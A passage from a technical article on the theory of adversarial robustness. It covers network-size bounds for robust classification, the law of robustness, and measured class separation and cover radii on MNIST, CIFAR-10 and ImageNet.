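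### Flat pieces in a thin shell

The theory mostly concerns ReLU networks. A ReLU unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function in each, so its decision boundary has at most one flat piece per region. With two-dimensional inputs, these pieces are line segments.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell count how many segments it takes to separate circles of radius r₁ and r₂ at a budget of ε. The boundary has to stay between the radii r₁ + ε and r₂ − ε. The longest segment that fits touches the inner edge of this ring at its midpoint and ends on the outer edge. Seen from the centre, it spans an angle of 2 · arccos((r₁ + ε)/(r₂ − ε)), so a full turn takes at least

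π / arccos((r₁ + ε)/(r₂ − ε))

segments. For circles of radius 1 and 3, a triangle is enough to separate the data themselves. A budget of 0.5 takes four segments, 0.9 takes eight and 0.99 takes 23.

Their Theorem 7 extends this to concentric spheres in d dimensions. Let R be the radius midway between the spheres and s the slack, D/2 − ε, so that the boundary lies between the radii R − s and R + s. The boundary surrounds the inner edge of this shell, so its area is at least that of the inner edge. A single flat piece inside the shell fits into a (d − 1)-dimensional ball of radius √(4sR). Dividing one area by the other gives a lower limit on the number of linear regions, which the paper prints as

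2√π · Γ((d+1)/2)/Γ(d/2) · (R/4s)^((d−1)/2),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The printed proof uses R for the radius of the inner edge, which should be R − s. The correct version has (R − s)²/(4sR) in place of R/4s. For radii 1 and 3 in 100 dimensions, it requires about 6 × 10³³ regions at ε = 0.9.

The corrected formula grows exponentially with d only if s is below about 0.17R, which in this example means a budget ε above 0.66. This restriction is only a weakness of the proof. The angle argument for circles also works in higher dimensions, where each flat piece, seen from the centre, fits into a cone with half-angle θ = arccos((r₁ + ε)/(r₂ − ε)). Covering every direction takes at least 2/(sin θ)^(d−1) cones. In 100 dimensions, that is about 8 billion at ε = 0.5 and about 680 at ε = 0. So the number of regions grows exponentially even for a network that only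 has to classify the data correctly, and requiring robustness makes it grow much faster.

### Many regions from few parameters

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell correctly conclude that robustness can require larger networks, but counting regions greatly overestimates how much larger. For example, it takes only 2,300 cuts to divide each of 100 axes into 24 intervals, but this splits the space into 24¹⁰⁰ boxes, or about 10¹³⁸.

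A network with one hidden layer can use this to separate the spheres at ε = 0.9:

- For each coordinate, 24 ReLU units compute a piecewise-linear approximation to its square. With pieces 0.175 wide between −2.1 and 2.1, the approximation is never too low and at most 0.0077 too high.
- The sum over 100 coordinates is the squared distance from the centre, plus an error of at most 0.77.
- In the inner tube the squared distance is at most 1.9² = 3.61, so the sum is below 4.38. In the outer tube the sum is at least 2.1² = 4.41, even if some coordinates exceed 2.1, because the last piece keeps rising.

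With 2,400 hidden units, a threshold of 4.4 therefore labels both tubes correctly. In general, the number of units this design needs grows in proportion to d^(3/2)/√s, which is much slower than exponential growth.

Adding layers reduces the required network size even further. Folding a sheet of paper five times through its centre and making one straight cut can produce a polygon with 32 sides. A ReLU network can fold the plane in the same way with four units per layer, so five layers and fewer than 100 parameters are enough to separate the two circles at ε = 0.99.

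### The cost of fitting balls

For arbitrary data there is no such formula to exploit. The size of network needed for robust memorisation, fitting n training points together with a ball of radius ρ around each, depends on how close ρ is to S/2, where S is again the smallest distance between training points of different classes. This is the robustness ratio,

λ = ρ / (S/2),

which lies between 0 and 1. Doubling all distances makes no difference, since the network can simply halve its inputs.

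A network that only has to fit the n training points themselves needs about √n parameters in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) proves upper and lower bounds for every ratio, using ℓ2 distances. The table shows these bounds for a dataset the size of MNIST (n = 60,000, d = 784), without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Range of λ | Parameters that are always enough | Example | Enough | Some datasets need |
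|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5n√d) | √n + d | λ = 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Up to 1/(5√d) | n · d^(1/4) · √λ + d | λ = 0.005 | 23,000 | 1,000 |
| Above that | n · d² · λ⁴ | λ = 0.5 | 2 × 10⁹ | 150,000 |
| | | λ = 0.9 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 500,000 |

In the first row, robustness doesn't require a larger network, but the balls are too small to be useful. In the second row, the network may be wrong on a tiny share of each ball, so strictly speaking it has no safe radius. At the ratios that a cover needs, the upper and lower bounds on network size are far apart.

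The lower bound for large ratios comes from the first layer. Suppose that the origin has one label and the d points at distance 1 along the axes have the other. If the first layer has m units, with m less than d, the input can change in at least d − m independent directions without affecting the layer's output. At least one of the axis points then lies within √(m/d) of a point that gives the same output as the origin. If m is less than λ²d, this distance is less than λ, so the balls of radius λ/2 around the origin and that axis point contain two points with the same output, and the network mislabels one of them. The first layer therefore needs at least λ²d units. For d = 784 and λ = 0.9, that is 636 units, each with 784 input weights.

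*Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) studies the width of a network, the number of units in its largest layer. With a fixed width w below d, the ratio that a network can guarantee shrinks like n^(−2/w) as training points are added, so keeping the ratio constant requires a width of order log n. This is consistent with the λ²d units above, because a width of order log n is known to be enough only when λ is below roughly 1/√d, or about 0.04 for MNIST. The constant in the n^(−2/w) bound is so large that, with 60,000 points, the bound rules out only widths of 1 and 2.

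A width of d + 6 is enough for any ratio below 1. The construction handles the training points one after another and measures distances by adding up squares, as in the example with the spheres. For two classes, a slightly simplified version works like this:

1. Carry the input x unchanged through every layer, which takes d units.
2. For each "+" training point, approximate the squared difference between x and that point in one coordinate at a time, and add up the results.
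3. Turn the total into a score that is 1 if x is within ρ of the training point, 0 if it is farther than S − ρ, and in between otherwise.
4. Keep the highest score so far. At the end, output "+" if it exceeds one half.

Any x in the ball around a "−" training point is at least S − ρ from every "+" point, so its score is 0. As λ approaches 1, the interval between ρ and S − ρ shrinks and the squares have to be more accurate. The number of layers is of order n · d · log(d/(1 − λ)), so it grows only logarithmically in 1/(1 − λ).

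### Between the balls

A network that fits the balls can still misclassify inputs between them. The network just described outputs "−" wherever no "+" training point is near. Suppose that the inner circle is the "+" class and its only training points are due east and due west, while the outer circle is densely sampled. With S = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the inner input due north is 1.41 from both "+" points, so its score is 0 and the network misclassifies it even without an adversarial perturbation. A nearest-neighbour classifier would get it right, because the outer circle is farther away, at a distance of 2.

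If the cover is fine enough, the balls around its points contain the whole tube. The size of a network that robustly memorises such a cover is roughly proportional to the number of training points, which grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension k.

In the worst case no network can avoid exponential growth. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, first prove that about n · d parameters are enough to memorise n points at any ratio below one half. (They count only non-zero weights, which is partly why this is lower than the n · d² · λ⁴ of Kim and colleagues.) They then turn to robust accuracy on new inputs. Their main theorem concerns two classes in the unit cube that are at least D apart and that a flat boundary separates perfectly. For some such classes, every ReLU network with fewer than order

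(1/D)^((d−1)/6)

parameters has a robust error above a fixed constant, as long as no part of the support is too rare. For D = 0.1 and d = 784, that is about 10¹³⁰ parameters. The theorem holds at any given fraction of the largest possible budget, however small.

The proof uses a grid of inputs that fills d − 1 of the dimensions, with neighbours D apart. Each grid point gets an arbitrary label, "+" or "−". In the last dimension, the "+" points sit very slightly above the middle and the "−" points very slightly below it. A flat boundary through the middle classifies all of them correctly, but an adversary can erase the difference with a tiny perturbation. A robust network must therefore rely on grid position, and because the labels are arbitrary, it has to store the label for each position. The number of arbitrary labels that a ReLU network can store grows only polynomially with its number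 of parameters, while the number of grid points is exponential in d.

With D = 0.1, this grid has 10⁷⁸³ points, and since each label is arbitrary, a cover has to contain practically all of them. The theorem therefore describes data for which both the cover and the network must be enormous, and it doesn't increase the network size needed per memorised training point.

If the data lie on a k-dimensional manifold, the lower bound of Li and colleagues becomes

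(√(k/d) / D)^(k/2),

with D measured in ℓ∞. For k = 20, d = 784 and D = 0.05, this is only about 110,000, apart from an unspecified constant. Their upper bound for manifolds, which their abstract describes as exponential in k, has an exponent of order k · log d. It also counts only perturbations that stay on the manifold, whereas the cover theorem is about an adversary who can leave it. Memorising a cover protects against that adversary too, with a network whose size is exponential in k and only polynomial in d.

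### How many parameters does smoothness take?

A different argument starts from the Lipschitz constant L. In 2021 Bubeck and Sellke proved a "universal law of robustness", according to which fitting n noisy training points with a smooth function takes about n · d parameters. As Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, restates it, any function from a family with P parameters that fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow has

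L ≥ a · √(nd/P),

up to constants and logarithmic factors, where a is the amount by which the mean squared training error falls below the noise level.

The law assumes that the inputs are isoperimetric, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on nearly all of them. For example, a function with Lipschitz constant L typically varies by only about L/√d over points spread evenly on a sphere of radius 1. A given function therefore has a probability of only about exp(−a²nd/L²) of matching n noisy labels, leaving out constants. P parameters produce roughly exp(P) noticeably different functions, ignoring a logarithmic factor in the exponent. For one of them to match the labels, P must be at least of order a²nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

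For MNIST, n · d is about 47 million, which is also the number of values a nearest-neighbour classifier stores. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) describes a two-layer network of this scale. If the data are high-dimensional and well separated, 2n hidden units, and so about 2n · d parameters, can fit all the labels with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with n.

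The law also assumes noisy labels, whereas the cover theorem assumes no noise. Without noise, L doesn't have to grow with the number of training points. For example, the score "2 minus the distance from the centre" fits any number of training points on the two circles with L = 1. The law therefore doesn't imply that a network needs n · d parameters to be robust in the cover theorem's setting. The law matters when a network fits wrong labels. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets are inaccurate or mislabelled.

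Later work has changed most of the other assumptions. The original proof limits the size of the parameters, and Bubeck and Sellke themselves found three-layer networks with unlimited weights that violate the law. Shmalo proved that two-layer ReLU networks satisfy it whatever their weights, up to a logarithmic factor. Peter extended the law to inputs that are less tightly concentrated and to samples that depend on one another. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) replaces the Lipschitz constant with the distance to the decision boundary. According to Peter's summary of the result, if a classifier from a finite family fits n training points, its average distance to the boundary is at most of order p/(n√d), where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the family and is at least n.

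Having n · d parameters doesn't guarantee smoothness, because the law gives only a lower bound. Peter cites a study by Bombari and colleagues in which random features models stayed fragile however many parameters they had, while another type of model became robust at about n · d parameters.

A large Lipschitz constant also doesn't prove that a classifier has adversarial examples, since the function may be steep only far from the data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) tries to connect the law to robust error on new inputs. It proves that a smooth function that overfits noisy labels must have a higher error under attack on new inputs than on its training set. But in the proof, this gap comes from the label noise, which no function can predict on new inputs, and it remains even when the perturbation budget is zero. The result is therefore more about overfitting than adversarial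 examples.

### Are real datasets like the worst cases?

Wu and colleagues doubt that real images are isoperimetric. For arbitrary inputs in a bounded space, they prove a weaker bound, that L is at least of order a · √(n/P), which requires about n parameters instead of n · d. They note that networks with about a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. A million is well above n but about 150 times smaller than n · d, so n · d parameters are not necessary in practice for CIFAR-10 at the budgets people use. The weaker bound does not show that n parameters are enough, because it is only a lower bound.

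The original law may also hold with a smaller d. Peter points out that the proof uses d only as a measure of how tightly smooth functions concentrate, so an effective dimension can replace it. If the effective dimension were equal to the intrinsic dimension of 13 to 26 that Pope and colleagues estimated for CIFAR-10, the law would require between 650,000 and 1.3 million parameters, close to the size that works. The agreement may be a coincidence, because those estimates are probably too low and intrinsic dimension isn't the same as concentration.

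The exponential bound of Li and colleagues is harder to apply to real data because it depends on labels that follow no pattern. Yang and colleagues had argued that robustness isn't inherently hard, since well-separated classes always have a smooth, robust classifier. Li and colleagues reply that such a classifier may be too complicated for any network of reasonable size, and they prove that this can happen when points on a grid are labeled at random. It doesn't happen for the concentric spheres, where 2,400 units are enough in 100 dimensions even though a cover of the spheres would be astronomically large. Labels on photographs of cats and dogs presumably follow far more of a pattern than random labels on a grid, but nobody has measured how complicated the most robust boundary between the two classes is.

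Li and colleagues conjecture that robust accuracy drops so sharply on test images because the networks are too small. But the adversarially trained networks they cite have nearly 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set, so those networks appear to be large enough to fit the balls around the training images. The networks' errors on test images occur outside those balls, where a training set that covers the classes too thinly would cause the same failure in a network of any size.

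## How far apart are real classes, and can the distance be known?

How closely a training set has to cover the data depends on the class gap, D. For the two circles, D is 2 by construction. Nobody knows D for photographs, because it depends on every image that could occur, and researchers can only measure distances between the images they have.

### Measured distances

Yang and colleagues made such measurements for four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's photographs into nine broad classes. For each training and test image, they used an exact nearest-neighbour search to find the closest training image with a different label, in ℓ∞ distance. The table gives the smallest distances they found. As before, S is the smallest distance between training points of different classes.

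| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Closest training pair, S | Closest test–training pair | S / 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

A classifier can be right on the whole tube only if the gap is larger than 2ε, and S is larger than 2ε in all four datasets. In CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 54 of the 255 brightness steps in at least one colour value of a pixel, while the usual adversary can change each value by at most 8 steps.

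These figures leave out a few images. One SVHN picture appears twice in the training set, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5, which would make S zero. Yang and colleagues removed both copies and one very noisy example, three images out of 73,257. In Restricted ImageNet, they removed three pictures that each appeared once as a cat and once as a dog, along with two very noisy examples. Removing plain errors is reasonable, but S depends on a single pair of images, so leaving out different images can change it a lot. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.235 for Restricted ImageNet instead of 0.180, perhaps because the images were prepared differently.

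A large distance between classes doesn't mean that each class forms a tight group. Yang and colleagues repeated their measurements with random labels. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label was 0.479 with the real labels and 0.476 with the random ones. The ℓ∞ distance depends only on the pixel value that differs most, and two photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one pixel value, even if both show cats. The labels matter more for the closest pairs. Random labels lowered S from 0.212 to 0.125 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.737 to 0.231 on MNIST, so the most similar images tend to share a label.

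### A robust classifier that nobody can build

Yang and colleagues argue from this separation that robustness and accuracy need not conflict. Their Theorem 4.2 concerns classes that are at least 2r apart. The classifier scores each class by the distance from the input to that class's support, divided by r, and picks the class with the lowest score. For a real input, the score of its own class is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Moving the input by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so the right score stays below 1 and the others stay above it. The classifier is therefore right on the whole tube for every budget below r, and its scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1/r.

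With two classes, half the difference between the scores is enough. At every point between the circles, this equals 2 minus the distance from the centre, the same score as in the earlier example.

The theorem proves only that such a classifier exists. Calculating the scores requires the distance to every input that could occur with a given label, which no finite sample provides. Replacing the supports with training points gives the nearest-neighbour classifier, which Yang and colleagues note is a different classifier on any finite sample. Its guarantee again depends on the cover radius δ. The existence theorem corresponds to the case δ = 0, where the limit δ < D − 2ε becomes ε < D/2.

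Yang and colleagues trained some networks on both the training and test sets to check whether ordinary networks can represent a robust classifier for these images. At the budgets in the table, these networks had at least 99.9% accuracy under attack on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Their best CIFAR-10 network trained without the test images reached about 52%. So the networks are large enough to fit these images robustly, and the difficulty is doing it for images they haven't seen. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the problem is generalisation, and stresses the amount of training data.

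Park and colleagues object that separation is not enough, because an input can be far from every other class and still farther from the training images of its own class. They found that a nearest-neighbour classifier using ℓ∞ distance gets only 18% of CIFAR-10 test images right. (The paper's main table lists 82%, but the appendix shows that this is the error rate.) They propose a stricter condition, "alignment", which requires the largest distance within any class to be smaller than the gap between classes. None of their datasets meets it, and they conclude that the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy is inherent in the pixels.

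This conclusion goes too far, because alignment is sufficient for nearest neighbours to work but not necessary. The outer circle is 6 across and the class gap is 2, so the circles are not aligned, yet 32 training points are enough. The poor result on CIFAR-10 suggests that the training set covers the classes too thinly for this classifier, but a better classifier may still be possible.

### Why a sample overestimates the gap

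S is never smaller than D, and collecting more images can lower S but never raise it. Any error in using S to estimate D is therefore an overestimate, which is unsafe because it makes the limit D − 2ε too large.

The measurements fit this. All four datasets that Yang and colleagues studied have fewer test–training pairs than training pairs, and the closest test–training pair is farther apart than the closest training pair. STL-10, a set of larger photographs, has more test images than labelled training images. Its closest test–training pair is closer together than its closest training pair, with Park and colleagues measuring smallest distances of 0.345 and 0.369 respectively.

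S can greatly overestimate D in high dimensions. Suppose we fill 60,000 images of 784 pixels with random brightness values between 0 and 1, and give each image one of ten labels at random. All ten classes have the same support, so D is zero and no classifier can do better than guessing. But the closest two images with different labels would typically be about 0.84 apart, farther than the closest such pair in MNIST.

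A cover radius makes it possible to correct S, because D is at least S − 2δ, as shown earlier. The nearest-neighbour condition δ < D − 2ε is therefore certain to hold if δ < S − 2δ − 2ε, which rearranges to

δ < (S − 2ε)/3.

The safe-radius argument, which doesn't need D, requires only that δ + ε < S/2, which means δ < (S − 2ε)/2. The table gives the largest cover radius that each calculation allows at the usual budgets.

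| Dataset | Treating S as the true gap | Using S − 2δ as the gap | Safe-radius argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.537 | 0.179 | 0.269 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.075 |
| SVHN | 0.032 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.170 | 0.057 | 0.085 |

For CIFAR-10, the correction reduces the limit from 0.15 to 0.05, or to 0.075 with the better argument. MNIST seems to have ample room at a budget of 0.1, where the safe-radius limit is 0.27, but the limit falls to 0.07 at a budget of 0.3, which the Madry network uses. With the random images, a new image would typically be about 0.9 from the nearest training image with its label, so S − 2δ is negative and the correction rightly gives no guarantee.

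A test set provides some information even without δ. None of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images is closer than 0.220 to a training image of another class. If the test images are random draws, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.03% of inputs are closer than that. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that even if the supports do come close, the images involved are too rare to turn up in the test set. Such rare images should have little effect on robust accuracy, but the test result doesn't put a lower bound on the distance between the rarest inputs of two classes.

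### Searching for the closest pair

Instead of waiting for a close pair to turn up, one could look for it. Casares and Martin-Delgado propose to do this with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the inputs that somebody should label next. They use a support vector machine, whose margin is 1/|w|, where w is a vector perpendicular to its flat boundary. They define the "informativeness" of a candidate input x for class c as

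P_c(x) · |w_x|,

the probability that x belongs to the class, multiplied by the inverse of the margin after retraining with x included. A high score means that x is probably a member of the class and would narrow the margin a lot. The algorithm draws candidates at random, scores them and keeps the best one. With 300 draws, it has about a 95% chance of finding a candidate in the top 1%.

The calculation is designed for a quantum computer. If the computer has a memory that it can read in superposition, the running time grows only like a power of the logarithm of the number of training points and dimensions, whereas the usual linear algebra takes time that grows like a power of the numbers themselves. But Casares and Martin-Delgado later added an appendix explaining how to "dequantise" the algorithm, which means replacing it with a classical algorithm fast enough to reduce the quantum advantage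 from exponential to polynomial. The paper includes no experiments with either version.

The main obstacle is missing images, not computing time. An ordinary computer can compare all pairs of CIFAR-10 training images, which takes about 1.25 billion distance calculations, but this leaves out the images that nobody has collected. The algorithm isn't well suited to finding them. Random points in the space of images look like static, and the algorithm estimates class membership from a point's position relative to the boundary, which doesn't show whether the point could be a real photograph. The paper also allows candidates from a pool of real unlabelled images. That avoids the problem, but the search can then find only the closest pair in the pool.

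The margin can also understate the distance between curved classes. A flat boundary's margin depends on the distance between the classes' convex hulls, the shapes formed by filling in every hollow. Suppose one class is a single point and the other is an arc covering a third of a circle of radius 3 centered on that point. The classes are 3 apart, but the widest straight strip that fits between them is only 1.5 wide. Using that width as the gap would be safe but would require a finer cover than necessary.

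To separate the two full circles, a support vector machine needs the extra coordinate described earlier, the squared distance from the centre. This puts the circles at heights of 1 and 9, which are 8 apart, but the true gap is still 2, so using the transformed margin in the theorem would be unsafe. Both kinds of margin also use straight-line distances, so they don't give the ℓ∞ gap that the usual perturbation budgets require.

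### Is there a gap at all?

Casares and Martin-Delgado define classes so that they don't overlap. They count an input as a member of a class only if its membership probability is above 0.8, a threshold they call arbitrary. If this probability changes by at most M per unit of distance, the classes are at least 0.6/M apart, because the probability of belonging to the first class has to fall from 0.8 to 0.2 on the way to the second. But ambiguous inputs between the classes still occur, and a guarantee for the classes doesn't cover them.

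A strict gap seems unlikely for handwritten digits. Gradually closing the top of a 4 turns it into a 9, and a person could write every shape along the way. Unless there is a range of these shapes that nobody writes, the two supports meet and D is zero. Photographs can also be ambiguous, such as a picture of a cat next to a dog. The large measured distances may mean only that such images are rare or that the dataset's creators left them out.

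*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviews 77 papers on how data affect robustness. It lists class separation among the properties that help, but notes that there is no standard way to measure it on real datasets. The choice of norm alone can change how well separated the classes appear, as shown by the following minimum distances between classes in training sets, from Park and colleagues. The last column counts how many values differ between the two images.

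| Dataset | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Values that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 2.398 | 44 of 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.211 | 2.830 | 816 of 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.067 | 0 | 0 of 3,072 |

MNIST's classes are much farther apart than CIFAR-10's in ℓ∞ but closer together in ℓ2. The CIFAR-100 figures can't all describe the same images, since identical images have a distance of zero in every norm. Perhaps Park and colleagues removed duplicates only for the ℓ∞ measurement. If the same image really can belong to two of the 100 classes, D is zero.

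Text is harder still, because adding the word "not" can turn a positive review into a negative one. If distance is the number of changed words, the gap between the two classes is one word, and the largest budget the theorem could allow is less than half a word.

A zero gap rules out a guarantee for the whole tube, but robust accuracy can still be high. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, worked out the best possible accuracy for two Gaussian classes. When the centres are 6 apart in ℓ2 and the standard deviation is 1 in every direction, D is zero, but the best classifier is still right on 97.7% of inputs at a budget of 1, compared with 99.9% without an adversary.

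Recent theory is mixed on whether robustness and accuracy conflict when classes overlap. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, proved that the distance between the boundaries of an adversarially optimal classifier and the most accurate classifier is at most of order √ε, or of order ε if the most accurate boundary is regular enough. But *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) identifies a range of budgets at which no learning method can achieve the best worst-case rate for both ordinary error and error under attack. So the conclusion that robustness and accuracy need not conflict depends on the classes being separate.

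### Counting the errors that no classifier can avoid

One close pair is enough to make D small, but it costs a classifier only one error. A more useful measurement for robust accuracy is how many errors all the close pairs together force. Bhagoji and colleagues calculate this for two classes as follows:

1. Find every pair of images with different labels that are at most 2ε apart. An adversary can turn both images into the same one, so any classifier gets at least one of them wrong.
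2. Choose as many of these pairs as possible without using any image twice. If there are M such pairs, every classifier makes at least M errors.

By a classical theorem about matchings, adversarial pruning has to remove only M images to leave no close pair, so M errors are also enough. For example, with 2,000 images in each of the two classes and M = 200, the lowest possible error is 200/4,000, or 5%.

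The same idea works for whole distributions. Suppose we turn the distribution of one class into that of the other by moving probability, and let C be the smallest share that has to move farther than 2ε. If the two classes are equally common, the lowest possible error is (1 − C)/2. These bounds are named after optimal transport, the problem of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

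In ℓ∞, the bounds were uninformative. For 3s against 7s in MNIST, the lowest possible error was essentially zero at every budget below 0.5, the budget at which all images can be turned the same grey. For cats against horses in CIFAR-10, it stayed at zero up to about 0.2, twice the largest budget that defences could then handle. In *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, Pydi and Jog (2019) gave a simpler proof of the theorem and found a bound of zero for cats against dogs at budgets as high as 40/255 (0.157).

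The calculation is harder with more than two classes. Suppose an adversary can make any two of three images from different classes identical, but not all three at once. A classifier that guesses between the two possible labels is right half the time. If the adversary can make all three identical, guessing is right only a third of the time. An exact calculation therefore has to account for groups of three or more images as well as pairs. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) found in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* that these larger groups hardly matter in practice. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 3, there were 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, and including them didn't change the bound.

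García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, also leave out the larger groups to make the problem tractable, and test their algorithms on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the bounds from counting errors to other losses, such as cross-entropy, which most networks minimise in training.

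With all ten classes and the full training sets, Dai and colleagues found that the lowest possible error was far below what networks achieve.

| Dataset and ℓ2 budget | Lowest possible error | Best certified network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.52 | 0 | 27% |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 0 | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0 | 60% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.0 | 0 | 80% |

Some of these zeros must have been rounded down. The closest pair of MNIST images from different classes that Park and colleagues report is 2.398 apart in ℓ2, so at a budget of 1.52 at least one error in 60,000 images is unavoidable. That pair also rules out a guarantee for the whole tube at any ℓ2 budget above 1.2.

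The table's comparison also favors the optimal classifier, which is computed with every image and label available. It is fairer to measure the networks' error on their training images. On three CIFAR-10 classes, Dai and colleagues found that adversarial training couldn't get this error much below 60% at a budget where the optimal error was close to zero.

All these bounds have the same weakness as S, because they describe a sample and not the classes it came from. For the 60,000 random images, the calculation would give a lowest possible error of zero at every ℓ∞ budget up to about 0.4, although no classifier can do better than guessing on new ones. Pydi and Jog warn that the true bounds may not be zero. To explore this, they added Gaussian noise to the images, with a standard deviation of half the average distance between the two classes' images. The lowest possible error on CIFAR-10 at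 an ℓ2 budget of 3 then rose from 0 to 25%. Much of this increase comes from the noise, so the 25% is not an estimate for real photographs. Two images at the average distance would be two standard deviations apart, and 16% of their noisy copies would end up on the wrong side of the midpoint even without an adversary.

There seem to be no comparable measurements for the full ImageNet, for text, or for data that combine text and images. The available figures for ImageNet are mostly the accuracies of particular networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists robust ImageNet classifiers with ordinary accuracies of about 70% to 79%, which fall to between 39% and 54% under strong ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255. In Restricted ImageNet, the closest training images of different classes are nearly six times as far apart as this budget requires, so close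 pairs would not explain so many errors there. But the full dataset has 1,000 classes instead of nine, including many breeds of dog, and its classes could be much closer together.

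## Do real training sets cover their data closely enough?

Real training sets of ordinary images do not cover their data closely enough when distance is measured pixel by pixel. The theorem requires the cover radius δ to be less than D − 2ε. Without an adversary, ε is zero and the condition becomes δ < D. If that held, every possible input would be closer to some training point of its own class than to any training point of another class. A nearest-neighbour classifier would then make no errors on ordinary test images, but on real datasets it makes many.

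### What a nearest-neighbour error proves

When the classifier misclassifies a test image, some training image of another class is at least as close to it as the nearest one of the right class. Training images of other classes are always at least D away, so the nearest image of the right class must be too. If the labels are correct, a single error therefore disproves the cover condition at every budget.

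A nearest-neighbour error also gives a minimum value for δ. The wrong-class training image that caused the error is at least as far from the test image as the distance between the closest test–training pair of different classes. The nearest training image of the right class is at least that far away too, so δ can't be smaller than that distance. Park and colleagues measured these distances, and the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classification, in several norms.

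| Dataset and norm | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Closest training pair, S | δ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 96.9% | 2.398 | 2.775 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 78.9% | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 35.5% | 2.830 | 2.836 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18.2% | 0.211 | 0.220 |
| Restricted ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 21.2% | 0.235 | 0.271 |

In every row δ is larger than S, and S is at least as large as D. The limits on the cover radius calculated earlier from Yang and colleagues' distances were 0.537 for MNIST and 0.150 for CIFAR-10 if S is the true class gap, and 0.269 and 0.075 with the safe-radius argument. The real cover radius is at least 1.5 times the larger limits and about three times the smaller ones.

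Wrong labels might explain some of the 308 errors on MNIST in ℓ2, but they can hardly explain the 6,454 on CIFAR-10. The classifier's accuracy is an upper limit on the share of test images that the training set covers closely enough. For CIFAR-10, where guessing would be right 10% of the time, that share is at most 35.5% in ℓ2 and 18.2% in ℓ∞. The true share could be much lower, because a correct answer doesn't show that the nearest training image was close. On the parallel squares, for example, one training point per class was enough to get correct answers.

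Measuring the cover radius of the test images directly would mean finding the distance from each test image to the nearest training image of the same class and taking the largest. Park and colleagues report a different quantity, the "clustering factor", which is the largest distance between two images of the same class. In ℓ∞ it is 1 for every dataset, the most that two images can differ. In ℓ2 it is about 52 for CIFAR-10, so these figures show only that the cover radius of the CIFAR-10 test images is between 2.8 and 52.

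Park and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and it classified 93% of the test images correctly. So a dense cover isn't necessary for ordinary accuracy. The network must be using regularities in the images that distances between pixels don't capture.

### What a test set can establish

Suppose a dataset did better, and each of 10,000 test inputs had a training point of its own class within a distance t chosen in advance. If a share p of all inputs had no such training point, the chance of drawing none of them in 10,000 tries would be (1 − p)^10,000. This chance falls below 5% once p exceeds 0.03%, so we could be 95% confident that p is smaller than that.

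We would need about three million test inputs to lower the limit to one input in a million. No number of test inputs lowers the limit to zero, so a test set cannot prove that a training set is a δ-cover.

A limit on the uncovered share is enough for robust accuracy, and we don't need to know D. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, each test input is safe up to a distance of (b − a)/2, where a and b are again the distances to the nearest training points of its own class and of any other. If this distance exceeded ε for all 10,000 test inputs, we could be 95% confident that robust accuracy is at least 99.97%.

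The same statistics can show that coverage is poor. The 308 errors on MNIST give 95% confidence that at least 2.8% of digits are uncovered in ℓ2. For CIFAR-10, the lower bound is 63.7% of images.

All these limits assume that the test inputs are drawn independently at random from the inputs the classifier will receive. A test set from the same source as the training set may have the same gaps. If nobody photographed cars in fog, the test set can't show that the training set lacks such photos.

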